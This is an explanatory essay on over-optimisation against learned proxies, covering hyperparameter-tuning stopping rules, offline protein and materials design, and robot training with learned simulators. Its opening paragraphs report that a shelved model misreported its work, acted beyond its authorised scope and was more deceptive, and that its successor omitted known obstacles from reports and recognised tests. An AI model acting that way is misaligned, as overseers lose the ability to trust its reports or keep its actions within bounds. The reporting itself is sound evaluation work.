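In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do complex tasks with less human help. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relayed the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model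 over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users about its work. Unlike in 2025, OpenAI already had tests for this kind of behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the predecessor, describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Journal's report did not name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. This time OpenAI stopped the release because of the bad results, even though the model had improved in other ways.

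The public evidence does not show whether over-optimisation against a learned reward caused these faults. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models. Too much reward for finishing tasks could produce that pattern, but that reward could come from a fixed rule rather than a learned model, and a change in the training data might have the same effect. Later statements don't settle the question. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the need for more time to meet safety standards as the reason for holding models back. By then the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI's safety report on the successor, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found it similar to GPT-6 Astra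 on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its accounts of its work. The successor also showed more signs of recognising tests, so its good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

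## Tuning hyperparameters until the remaining gain is smaller than the noise

Someone tuning an ordinary machine-learning model has an advantage over a chatbot developer because they can try each candidate and measure how well it does. The candidates are combinations of *hyperparameters*, the settings chosen before training, such as the size of the training algorithm's steps or the number of decision trees in a model. One trial can take hours, so people often use *Bayesian optimisation*, which uses a surrogate to help choose the next combination to try.

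The surrogate is usually a *Gaussian process*, which predicts a value for every setting and gives each prediction a standard deviation. Before any trials, it might predict an error rate of 10% everywhere, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose a trial of one setting then gives 8%, and the assumed correlation between that setting and its neighbour is 0.8. The neighbour's prediction moves 0.8 of the way, to 8.4%, and its standard deviation shrinks to 2 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 1.2 points. The assumed correlation falls with distance, so predictions for distant settings hardly change. The computer next tries a setting with a low predicted error or a high uncertainty, measures the result and updates the surrogate.

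These measurements keep correcting the proxy. In the toy design problem, a real test at x = 2 would have given zero instead of the predicted 4, and the engineer could have refitted the proxy and looked elsewhere. An overstated prediction wastes one trial instead of ruining the result. (Protein designers working from a fixed set of old measurements can't correct their proxy this way.) The search also returns the best setting it has measured, so the measured result can't get worse. The decision to stop therefore depends only on whether the possible remaining gain justifies another trial.

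### A limit on the remaining gain

Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, estimate headroom from the surrogate's confidence bounds. If the surrogate predicts an error of μ(x) for setting x, with standard deviation σ(x), the bounds are

lower(x) = μ(x) − √β · σ(x)

upper(x) = μ(x) + √β · σ(x)

where β controls how cautious they are. *Regret* here means the error of the best setting tried so far minus the error of the best setting in the whole search range. If the bounds hold, the best setting tried is no worse than the smallest upper bound among the tried settings, and no setting anywhere beats the smallest lower bound. Therefore

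regret ≤ (smallest upper bound among tried settings) − (smallest lower bound anywhere)

If the first number is 10.3% and the second is 9.0%, further tuning can gain at most 1.3 points. More trials narrow the bounds and usually lower that limit.

The search should stop when this limit is smaller than the noise in the measurements. Makarova and colleagues measure error by *cross-validation*, which splits the data into k equal parts called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until every fold has been the test set. The average over the folds is the setting's score. If the k results have a standard deviation of s, the variance of the average is approximately

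(1/k + size of test fold / size of training data) · s²

With ten folds, each test fold is a ninth the size of its training data, so the variance is multiplied by 1/10 + 1/9, or about 0.211. If the ten results have a standard deviation of 2 points, the score's standard error is √(0.211 × 4), or about 0.92 points. It would be 0.63 if the results were independent, but the training sets overlap heavily, and the 1/9 term allows for this. The search stops once the limit on regret falls below 0.92 points.

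### Two gaps

The surrogate approximates the cross-validation score, which approximates the true objective, the error on new data. Further trials make the surrogate more accurate, but they don't bring the cross-validation score closer to the error on new data, because every trial uses the same data.

Makarova and colleagues show how the gaps combine. Suppose every setting's score is within ε of its true error. The score may flatter the chosen setting by ε and penalise the truly best setting by ε, so the chosen setting's true error exceeds the best possible by at most

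2ε + regret

If ε and the regret are both 0.92 points, the limit is 2.76 points, and perfect tuning would only lower it to 1.84. This makes stopping reasonable, although the 0.92 used for ε is a standard error, which measures the typical error, and the formula calls for the maximum.

I think the threshold is probably too high in many cases. Some folds are harder than others for every setting, and this raises s without making it harder to tell which setting is better. The noise in the difference between two settings' scores on the same folds would be a better guide, for the same reason that a trainer should compare checkpoints question by question.

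The second gap also allows true performance to fall while the measured score improves. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer looked for this in the published records of seven large tuning studies in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). They left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved the test error. In about 60% of the remaining runs, no earlier choice had a lower test error than the final one. In about 10% of them, the final choice was worse than the first setting tried. These figures may exaggerate the problem a little, because the test errors are noisy too and the winner's curse applies to the lowest of them.

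### What the rule saved

Makarova and colleagues tuned two methods that combine many decision trees, random forests and XGBoost, on 19 small datasets. They compared each stopping rule with a full run of 200 trials:

| Stop when | Time saved, random forest | Time saved, XGBoost | Rise in test error, random forest | Rise in test error, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret limit is below the noise (factor 0.21) | 32% | 14% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
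| Same rule with a factor of 0.5 | 58% | 22% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| No improvement in 50 trials | 50% | 50% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| No improvement in 10 trials | 84% | 84% | 3.1% | 5.1% |

The rises are relative, so a 0.4% rise turns an error rate of 10% into about 10.04%. The noise rule lost the least quality partly because it stopped latest. The middle two rows for random forests give the fairest comparison. There, the looser noise rule saved more time than waiting for 50 trials without improvement and lost slightly less quality. In some runs, stopping early lowered the test error, as one would expect if the full run had overtuned.

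Another experiment used neural networks for which earlier researchers had recorded the result of every setting, so the true regret was known. Makarova and colleagues replaced the noise threshold with a chosen tolerance for regret. With a tolerance of 0.01, all 200 runs stopped, but 41 had a regret above it. With a tolerance of 0.0001, 112 runs stopped and 12 had a regret above it.

The limit on regret failed in 10% to 20% of the runs that stopped. One likely reason is that the experiments used a fifth of the theoretical value of β, as is common practice. With nine hyperparameters and 100 trials, this narrows the bounds from 5.3 standard deviations either side of the prediction to 2.4. The surrogate was also fitted to only the better half of the trials. Both choices make the rule stop early enough to be useful, but the theoretical guarantee no longer applies.

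### Sharper estimates of headroom

Wilson (2024), in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, estimates the probability that the regret is small enough. The user chooses a tolerance ε and an acceptable risk δ, and the procedure repeats these steps after each trial:

1. Draw many complete functions at random from the surrogate, each consistent with the measurements so far.
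2. Find the best value of each function.
3. Count the share of functions in which the candidate setting is within ε of that best value.
4. Stop if the share is high enough to put the risk below δ, after allowing for sampling error.

Wilson's rule can stop much sooner than one based on confidence bounds. Suppose noisy measurements leave a setting's error uncertain by 1 point either way, but that setting is the best in every function drawn from the surrogate. Its regret is zero in every draw, even though its upper and lower bounds are still far apart. In one of Wilson's tests, on noisy functions of four variables with a correctly specified surrogate, his rule stopped after a median of 86 trials and met the tolerance 96% of the time. The rule based on confidence bounds typically ran to the limit of 256 trials.

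Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, instead tighten the bounds. They study a search that always tries the setting with the best optimistic bound. No other setting can beat that bound, so the regret of the chosen setting is at most the distance between its two bounds. The standard proof makes both bounds wide enough to hold across the whole search range. Wang and colleagues point out that only the optimistic bound needs to be that wide, because the pessimistic one applies only to the setting already chosen. In a four-variable example after 20 trials, this shrinks the pessimistic bound from 10.2 standard deviations to 3.7. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the limit on regret falls from 0.203 to 0.138.

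### Whether the next trial is worth its cost

None of these limits takes account of what a trial costs. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, stop when no untried setting has an *expected improvement* greater than its cost. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero:

EI = σ · ( φ(z) + z · Φ(z) ), where z = (best error so far − μ) / σ

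Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best error so far is 10%, and the surrogate predicts 10.5% for another setting, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Then z = −0.5 and the expected improvement is 0.20 points, although the setting will probably do worse than the current best. The trial is worth running if the user needs an expected gain of 0.1 points to justify it, but not if they need 0.3.

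The rule comes from the Pandora's box problem, in which someone pays to open boxes with uncertain prizes and keeps the best one. When the prizes are independent, the rule is optimal if combined with a matching rule for choosing which box to open next. Hyperparameter settings are not independent, because each trial changes the predictions for others. For that case, Xie and colleagues prove only that, after subtracting the cost of the trials, the search does at least as well on average as stopping after the first trial. In their experiments, the rule usually matched or beat the alternatives.

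A rule that looks only one trial ahead can also stop a search too soon. Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*, study searches that can pause a model's training and resume it later, so each decision is whether to train for one more stretch. Suppose each stretch uses compute worth 1 point, the next one will bring no improvement, and the one after that will bring 3 points. The rule stops because the next stretch would gain nothing and use compute worth 1 point, but two stretches would gain 3 points for compute worth 2.

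Vu and colleagues prove that looking one step ahead is enough if the rule's condition for stopping, once met, would stay met however long training continued. This can fail when a model improves slowly at first, or when one model's progress makes another look more promising. To see how often this matters, they took 840 situations in which the rule had stopped training and reduced each to a version small enough to calculate the best decision exactly. Stopping was optimal in 72.5% of them, and in 89.8% it lost less than the cost of one more stretch of training. It was optimal more often when training was expensive (84% at the two highest costs, 68% at the others).

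They then added a correction that looks two steps ahead. Under the surrogate's predictions, this correction can never lower the expected result. On recorded training curves, it clearly helped in two of 21 combinations of benchmark and cost, and clearly hurt in three. Improving the surrogate was more reliable than looking further ahead. A surrogate that shared more information between settings improved the simple rule on average and didn't clearly hurt it in any combination.

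*Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning* (2025) proposes stopping when the score minus the cost falls far enough below its peak, similar to the decline rule for checkpoints. Expected-improvement stopping did better in all 21 combinations, although Vu and colleagues ran the competing method without its component that learns from earlier tasks.

### How an overconfident surrogate hides a better setting

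All these estimates of headroom require the surrogate's uncertainty to be right. *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization* (2021) explains that a surrogate is *calibrated* if its 80% intervals contain the true result 80% of the time. If the intervals are too narrow, the surrogate can show almost no headroom even when a much better setting exists.

Suppose someone is tuning a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.1, a range of four powers of ten. They try both ends, and each gives an error of 10%. The surrogate started with a prediction of 10% everywhere and a standard deviation of 2 points, so it still predicts 10% everywhere. Its uncertainty in the middle depends on its *length scale*, l, the distance over which it assumes that results stay similar. With a common choice of Gaussian process and exact measurements a distance D apart, the standard deviation halfway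 between them is

2 · √( 1 − 1/cosh( D² / 4l² ) )

Suppose the true error at the middle setting, 0.001, is 7%. With bounds two standard deviations wide, two length scales give very different results:

| Length scale, in powers of ten | Standard deviation in the middle | Limit on regret | Expected improvement | True headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 points | 0.70 points | 0.14 points | 3 points |
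| 1 | 1.96 points | 3.93 points | 0.78 points | 3 points |

With the longer length scale, the limit on regret is below the noise threshold of 0.92 points, so the search stops. Expected-improvement stopping also ends the search if a trial is worth running only when its expected gain is at least 0.5 points. Under this surrogate, the middle setting has only a 0.4% chance of beating the ends by 0.92 points, so Wilson's rule would probably stop the search too. With the shorter length scale, the search continues and tries the middle setting next. Real measurements can correct the surrogate only while the search continues, and with the longer length scale it stops just before the trial that would have revealed the mistake.

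Learning the length scale from the data doesn't necessarily help. Two equal results are about 1.26 times as likely under the longer length scale as under the shorter one, and even longer length scales fit better. Choosing the length scale by maximum likelihood would therefore make the surrogate more overconfident.

Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters. They ran searches on random functions of six variables with a tolerance of 0.1, first giving the surrogate the correct length scale and other settings, then making it learn them during the search. The table gives the average number of trials and the share of runs that met the tolerance:

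| Rule | Trials, settings known | Success | Trials, settings learned | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 483 | 100% | 124 | 72% |
| Wilson | 14 | 96% | 8 | 20% |
| Confidence bounds, as in Makarova and colleagues | 40 | 100% | 10 | 18% |
| No early stopping | 512 | 100% | 512 | 100% |

Each run began with five fixed trials, so the second and third rules stopped almost at once when the surrogate had to learn its settings. The comparison puts Makarova's method at a disadvantage, because it normally waits for 20 trials before it can stop. The new bound performed better because it is so conservative. With known settings, it used 94% of the budget and reached an average regret of 0.002, one-fiftieth of what the user had asked for.

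Searching longer doesn't always fix the problem. On a standard six-variable test function, Wilson found that a third of the searches overestimated how smooth the function was and settled on a local minimum 0.12 above the global minimum. In an example from *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020), a search with a wrong prior kept testing near x = 10, although the minimum was near x = −3. A method with wider confidence bounds found the minimum, but took longer than the ordinary method when the prior was correct.

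Wilson recommends priors that favour shorter length scales and larger variances, or averaging over many plausible length scales instead of choosing one. Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* that these searches usually involve few trials, which makes it difficult to check the calibration directly. When a rule says to stop, a cautious user could still try a few settings at random and see whether the results fall within the predicted intervals. If the surrogate is calibrated, two or more of five results should fall outside their 90% intervals only about 8% of the time. This tests the surrogate's intervals but doesn't measure headroom, which roboticists can measure from true outcomes. Random trials are also a poor way to find a small region of better settings. If the region covers 1% of the search range, it takes about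 300 trials to have a 95% chance of hitting it.

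## Designing proteins and materials with a learned predictor

Protein engineers often have to finish a whole search before they can test any of its results. They have a fixed set of past measurements, and the next laboratory experiment begins only once they have chosen their designs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field, describe the usual method:

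1. Fit a surrogate, normally a neural network, to the measured designs by minimising its squared error.
2. Start from a known design, usually the best one.
3. Take T steps of gradient ascent on the surrogate's prediction, and submit the result.

A protein sequence is a string of letters, so the engineer first replaces each letter with numbers that can change gradually, such as a log-probability for each possible amino acid.

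Unlike in Bayesian optimisation, no new measurements correct the surrogate until the search ends. One popular test problem uses 51,715 measured variants of a green fluorescent protein, which differ from the natural version by 3.7 mutations on average. The protein has 237 amino acids, so there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible sequences, and the search soon moves beyond the measured variants.

The number of steps, T, is therefore a stopping rule, and we can't use the surrogate's score to choose it. Each step moves the design toward a higher predicted value, so the prediction can keep rising after the true value has peaked, as in the toy design problem. T is also hard to interpret without the step size, because larger steps cover the same distance in fewer steps.

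### Real proteins along the path of a search

Few people measure designs from the middle of a search, because an engineer who only wants a good protein has no use for them. Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023) did so at Dyno Therapeutics, in *Beyond the training set*. They redesigned the protein shell (capsid) of adeno-associated virus (AAV), which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells, and tested sequences from every stage of several searches.

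Predicted quality rose as the search progressed, because the search was optimising for it. The surrogate's squared error also rose steeply, and by the later stages most of the designs failed basic requirements for a working protein. The surrogate still had a low error on a random held-out sample of the original data, but that sample contained proteins similar to those it had trained on, so the low error did not show how accurate it would be on the search's new designs.

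A harder test might do better. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) measured the surrogate's error on high-scoring designs kept out of its training data, which should be more like the designs a search produces. They ran five design methods eight times each and compared each surrogate's error with the true score of the best design it led to. They also tried a measure of ranking quality, which is the share of the surrogate's top k designs that belong to the true top k, averaged over every k. It is about 0.5 for a random ordering and 1 for a perfect one.

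The table shows rank correlations with the final score. A positive number means that surrogates with lower error, or better ranking, led to better designs:

| Task | Low error | Good ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of a four-legged robot (Ant) | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Shape of another robot (D'Kitty) | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Superconducting material | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| DNA sequence of 8 letters | −0.24 | 0.52 |
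| DNA sequence of 10 letters | −0.57 | −0.09 |

With 40 runs, a correlation smaller than about 0.31 could easily be chance. The only error correlation larger than that has the wrong sign: on the longer DNA sequences, surrogates with lower error tended to produce worse designs. Ranking quality predicted design quality better than error did on every task, but only two of its correlations are clearly above zero. For D'Kitty, the paper gives 0.64 for ranking quality in one place and 0.50 in another.

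As with best-of-n, only the order of the predictions determines which design ranks first. Tan and colleagues therefore trained surrogates to put designs in the right order, and the two versions of their method had the best average ranks among 22 methods. The surrogate explains only part of this result. On the Ant task, giving plain gradient ascent a ranking-based surrogate raised its score from 0.273 to 0.280, while the full method reached 0.949. The full method took 200 steps of size 0.001, whereas the benchmark's recommended step size for this task is about 0.39. If the plain version used the recommended size, much of the difference may come from how far each search moved.

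### Lowering predictions where the search ends

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, change the surrogate so that the choice of T matters less. Their conservative objective models (COMs) learn to give low predictions at the points a search would reach:

1. Take designs from the training data and run T steps of gradient ascent from each on the current surrogate.
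2. Adjust the surrogate to lower its predictions at the end points, raise them on the training data, and keep its squared error small.
3. Repeat both steps throughout training, since the end points move as the surrogate changes.
4. Start from the best known design and search for the same T steps.

Writing f(x) for the surrogate's prediction and y for the measured value, the training procedure minimises

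½ · average of (f(x) − y)² + α · (average f at the end points − average f on the data)

where α sets how cautious the surrogate is.

The toy problem shows the effect. The data lie evenly between x = 0 and x = 0.2, and the surrogate is a straight line through the origin. Suppose the step size and T would take plain gradient ascent from x = 0.2 to x = 2. Raising α flattens the line, which also shortens each step:

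| α | Slope of the line | Final design x | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.015 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.022 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.62 |

A moderate α brings the search close to the true peak, while too large an α keeps it near the data. Because the surrogate here is a straight line, the penalty also makes its predictions on the data less accurate, which a neural network could mostly avoid. The table also shows why the two values of T should match. With α = 0.022, a search with twice as many steps would end at x = 1.64, where the surrogate predicts 1.31 but the true value is 0.59.

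Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the network and the true objective, a large enough α keeps the surrogate's average prediction at the end points no higher than their average true value. An individual design can still turn out worse than predicted. The bound also doesn't guarantee good designs, since a surrogate that predicts very low values everywhere outside the data would satisfy it.

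In practice they don't choose α directly. They scale the measured values to a standard deviation of 1, then require the average prediction to be no more than τ higher at the end points than on the data, with τ set to 0.5 for continuous designs and 2 for discrete ones. This caps the average predicted gain but doesn't ensure that the resulting α is large enough for the theorem to apply. They found that a larger τ made the search more stable, although a looser cap should make the surrogate's predictions less conservative.

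"Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization" set the number of gradient steps, T, to 50 for every task. Plain gradient ascent did well when the number of steps was well chosen by hand, but soon got worse with more steps. With conservative objective models (COMs), the true score held up as the number of steps grew.

How much this helps depends on the task. The scores below are for the best of 128 designs, averaged over eight runs, on a scale where 1 is the best design in the benchmark's full dataset. The benchmark hides the highest-scoring designs from the methods, so the best known design scores well below 1 on most tasks. The first four rows come from Tan and colleagues and the last two from Trabucco and colleagues:

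| Task | What the benchmark uses as the truth | Best known design | Plain ascent | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | Simulator | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.916 |
| D'Kitty robot | Simulator | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.949 |
| Superconductor | Learned model | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.460 |
| DNA, 8 letters | Laboratory measurements | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.953 |
| Fluorescent protein | Learned model | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
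| DNA that affects protein production | Learned model | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.699 |

On the robot tasks, plain ascent produced a worse design than the one it started from, while COMs produced a better one. On the three biological tasks, the two methods performed about equally well. This is good evidence that conservative training prevents over-optimisation where plain ascent causes it, but not that it produces better proteins.

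### Measuring how far the designs have drifted

Damani and colleagues leave the surrogate unchanged and measure how much its designs differ from the training data by training a second network, a classifier, to tell the two apart. If the classifier can do so easily, there is little reason to trust the surrogate's predictions for those designs.

At a given design, let p be its density in the training data and q its density among the search's designs. The classifier outputs ρ, the probability that the design came from the search. Its average loss there is

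−p · log(1 − ρ) − q · log ρ

which is smallest when ρ/(1 − ρ) = q/p. An output of 0.9 therefore means that such a design is nine times as common in the search as in the training data. Damani and colleagues would rather know 1/p, because the surrogate's error depends on how much training data lies nearby, but densities are hard to estimate for something as complicated as a protein. A classifier is easy to train.

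The engineer can then discard every design with ρ above a cutoff c and submit the best-scoring designs that remain. Kim and colleagues describe using the same output to limit T, by stopping while the designs still resemble the data. Damani and colleagues report that the classifier detected the drift in their capsid searches and could improve the choice of designs.

The engineer still has to choose a cutoff, and a cutoff chosen for one search doesn't carry over to another. Suppose a design from the first ten steps is equally common in the training data and among the search's designs, so ρ = 0.5. If the search runs for another 90 steps without producing more designs like it, their share of the search's designs falls to a tenth of what it was. A classifier trained on equal numbers from each side would then give the design about 0.09. The surrogate is no more accurate on that design, but the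 design now looks much safer. An engineer who changes T therefore needs a new cutoff. The classifier may also pick up differences that have nothing to do with quality, much as a harmless change of opening word uses up part of a KL budget.

Other methods build the limit into the search. Some optimise within a compressed representation of the designs and keep the search inside a sphere around its centre. Others use a generative model, trained to produce designs like those in the data, to steer the search away from unlikely ones. These constraints work only if the model of familiar designs is good. In one task from Trabucco and colleagues, each design was a robot controller with 5,126 numbers, and the methods had 3,200 examples to learn from. On a scale where the best known controller scored 1, the best design from conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS), a well-known method that uses a generative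 model, scored 0.14. Plain gradient ascent scored 1.04, though its results varied widely between runs.

### Prediction intervals for designs the model chose

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for calculating an interval that should contain a design's true value with a chosen probability. The interval shows how wrong a prediction might be, which a cutoff on familiarity does not.

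Ordinary *conformal prediction* uses a model's errors on measured examples to set the width of its prediction intervals. Suppose the surrogate's errors on nine proteins outside its training data are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If a tenth protein comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It has at least an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth error, so the 80% interval is the prediction plus or minus 0.8.

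This fails for designed proteins because they don't come from the same source as the training data. The search picks them for their high predictions, which favours proteins that the surrogate overestimates. The designs also depend on the training data, since different data would have produced a different surrogate and different designs. Fannjiang and colleagues call this *feedback covariate shift*.

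Their correction gives each measured protein a weight, equal to its probability under the design procedure divided by its probability in the original data. Suppose the six proteins with the smallest errors each get a weight of 0.5, and the other three and the new design each get a weight of 3. The nine known proteins then account for 12 of the total weight of 15, which is just enough for an 80% interval, so the interval has to extend to the largest error, 0.9. If the new design had a weight of 4, the known proteins would make up only 75% of the total and no finite interval would be wide enough, which is a clear warning that the search has gone too far.

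That version needs enough data to set some aside. With few measurements, Fannjiang and colleagues use all of them for training and test each possible true value of the new design in turn:

1. Suppose the design's true value is y, and add it to the data.
2. Leave out each protein in turn, refit the surrogate to the rest, and record its error on the one left out.
3. Weight each error by how likely the refitted surrogate would have been to choose that protein.
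4. Keep y in the interval if the new design's error is no larger than the weighted 90th percentile.

With 96 measured proteins and 111 possible values, this would mean fitting 10,767 surrogates. A shortcut reduces that to 97 for some simple surrogates, including the linear ones in the first experiment.

The resulting intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time, however bad the surrogate is. The engineer can also scale the errors by ensemble disagreement. Errors that all the members share still widen the intervals, because the calculation uses real measurements.

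The guarantee holds only if the engineer knows or can estimate both sets of probabilities, which is feasible when the original proteins came from a deliberate random process. The search must also never propose a protein that this process could not have produced. The 90% is an average over repeated data collection and design. If an engineer looks at many intervals and submits only the most promising designs, fewer than 90% of the intervals for those designs will hold, because of the winner's curse.

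### Using the intervals to decide how hard to optimise

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on fluorescent proteins that varied at 13 positions, with two options at each. Earlier researchers had measured the red and blue brightness of all 8,192 combinations, so the true value of each design was known. Fannjiang and colleagues trained the surrogate on 96, 192 or 384 of these combinations. The design procedure then sampled proteins with probability proportional to e^(λ × predicted brightness).

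Here λ has the same role as T. At λ = 0 every protein is equally likely to be picked. A protein with a predicted brightness one unit higher is about 7 times as likely to be picked at λ = 2, and about 400 times as likely at λ = 6. Over 2,000 repetitions, the 90% intervals for blue brightness contained the true value between about 90% and 92.4% of the time, so they were hardly wider than necessary. The intervals widened as λ rose. With 96 training proteins and λ = 4 or more, many covered the whole range of possible brightness, so the surrogate's predictions were almost useless.

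To choose λ, an engineer can calculate the share of designs whose interval lies entirely above the brightness of a known protein. With 384 training proteins, this share kept rising for blue up to λ = 6, the highest value tested. For red, it fell after λ = 2, even though the average prediction kept rising. The engineer would therefore stop at λ = 2 for red and continue to λ = 6 for blue. Calculating this share requires no new measurements, so it can serve as a stopping signal in offline design.

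A second experiment used AAV capsids that varied at seven positions. The true objective was how well the capsid packages its genetic cargo, which earlier researchers had measured for about 8.5 million sequences. The surrogate was a neural network, and λ ran from 1 to 7. The intervals again had close to 90% coverage. Their average width barely changed up to λ = 4, but by λ = 7 more than 17% of designs had an infinite interval. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest stopping at λ = 4 or 5.

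However, the true packaging ability of the designs was still rising at λ = 7, so stopping at 4 or 5 would have given up some real gain in return for more reliable predictions. The experiment also didn't test designs outside the data, because Fannjiang and colleagues could only check designs that were already among the measured sequences. At λ = 7 there were sometimes fewer than ten of these. In the searches that Damani and colleagues tested in the laboratory, most late designs didn't work at all. The two results are compatible, since Fannjiang's procedure chose among sequences like those in its training data, whereas the searches Damani tested moved steadily away from theirs.

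### Designs scored by another learned model

Most studies of offline design don't test their designs in a laboratory. For the fluorescent protein task, the benchmark trains another model on the measured sequences, scores new designs with it, and treats those scores as the truth. Researchers call this model an *oracle*, and it does the same job as a gold reward model. *Overconfident Oracles* (Surana, Grinsztajn et al., 2024) tested whether the choice of oracle affects which design method appears best.

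They first retrained the benchmark's own oracle with five random seeds and used each copy to rank 12 design methods. On the fluorescent protein task, three different methods came first under at least one seed. They then compared three oracles with different architectures, all built for the same task. These are some of the ranks out of 12:

| Design method | Benchmark's oracle | TAPE | ESM-1b |
|---|---|---|---|
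| BootGen, a generative method | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| COMs | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Plain gradient ascent | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| GFN-AL, another generative method | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 12 | 12 | 2 |

Bayesian optimisation came last under two oracles and second under the third. COMs beat plain gradient ascent under two oracles and lost to it under the other. At most one of these rankings can be right, and only laboratory tests could show which.

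Agreement between oracles doesn't prove success either. In a DNA task, BootGen came first under all five seeds, which Surana and colleagues attribute to BootGen exploiting the oracle's unreliability on unfamiliar sequences. The surrogate and the oracle usually learn from measurements of the same proteins, so they may share errors. If a search moves towards sequences that both models score too highly, it will look successful, and an engineer who used the oracle to choose T would set it too high.

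This weakens the claims made for proteins more than those made for robots, where a simulator calculates the score from the design. A simulator can also be wrong about real robots, but it doesn't become less accurate just because a design is unlike the training data. The short DNA sequences have real measurements too, but there are only 65,536 sequences and plain gradient ascent already scores 0.97 out of 1, so a better stopping rule has little room to help. Surana and colleagues recommend also checking whether a sequence is biologically plausible, which would catch some of the designs that an oracle wrongly scores highly.

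### Spreading the laboratory tests along the search

Another weakness of the usual benchmark score is that it is based on the best of 128 designs, and finding that design in practice would mean testing all 128. On the Ant task, the best design from COMs scored far above the best known design's 0.565, but the median scored only 0.519. An engineer who could build only one design would often have done better to keep the old one. Kim and colleagues describe a newer measure of stability that scores every design along the optimisation path against the best known one, partly because a good stopping point is hard to choose.

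An engineer who can run 128 tests can split them across several values of T, for example by testing 32 designs from each of four. This adapts a suggestion by Damani and colleagues to choose some designs from each range of classifier scores. If true values within a stage of the search have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two stages' averages has a standard error of 0.05, so a drop of 0.1 would usually be visible. Some tests would go to designs taken too early or too late in the search, but the results would show roughly where the real gain ended, and the engineer could use them to train the next surrogate.

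## Robots that choose actions with a learned simulator or scorer

Researchers can test a robot's policy between rounds of optimisation, whereas protein engineers often have to finish a search before measuring anything new. Robot trials are slow, so researchers often do most of the training inside a *dynamics model*, a network that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. They must decide when to stop training in the model and collect more data on the robot.

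### Training in several simulators at once

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, base that decision on an ensemble of dynamics models:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment, usually for 3,000 steps, and add the results to the data.
2. Train several dynamics models on all the data so far. They differ only in their initial parameters and in the order of the training examples.
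3. Improve the policy on simulated runs, picking one model at random to predict each step.
4. After every five updates, test the policy in each model separately, and continue if it has improved in more than 70% of them.
5. If the policy fails this test for 25 updates, go back to step 1.

With five models, the policy has to improve in at least four. The test doesn't account for the size of each change, so a policy can pass even if its average score falls. For example, it could gain 3, 2, 1 and 1 points in four models and lose 10 in the fifth.

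When Kurutach and colleagues trained a policy on a swimming task with a single learned model, the policy over-optimised. By the end of each round of training, its predicted performance had risen but its real performance had fallen. A physics simulator stood in for the real world in these experiments. Results improved as the number of models increased from one to 5, 10 and 20, most noticeably on the harder tasks. Picking a model at random for each step worked more reliably than averaging the models' predictions, which still let the policy over-optimise on one task. Random switching makes any one model's errors harder to exploit, while an average acts like a single model with fixed errors.

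Kurutach and colleagues also compared several ways of deciding when to end a round. A fixed number of updates worked well if the number was right, and the ensemble test worked well on every task. Testing the policy in the real environment was not the best rule. They explain that it was too cautious, so the policy explored less and the next models learned from poorer data.

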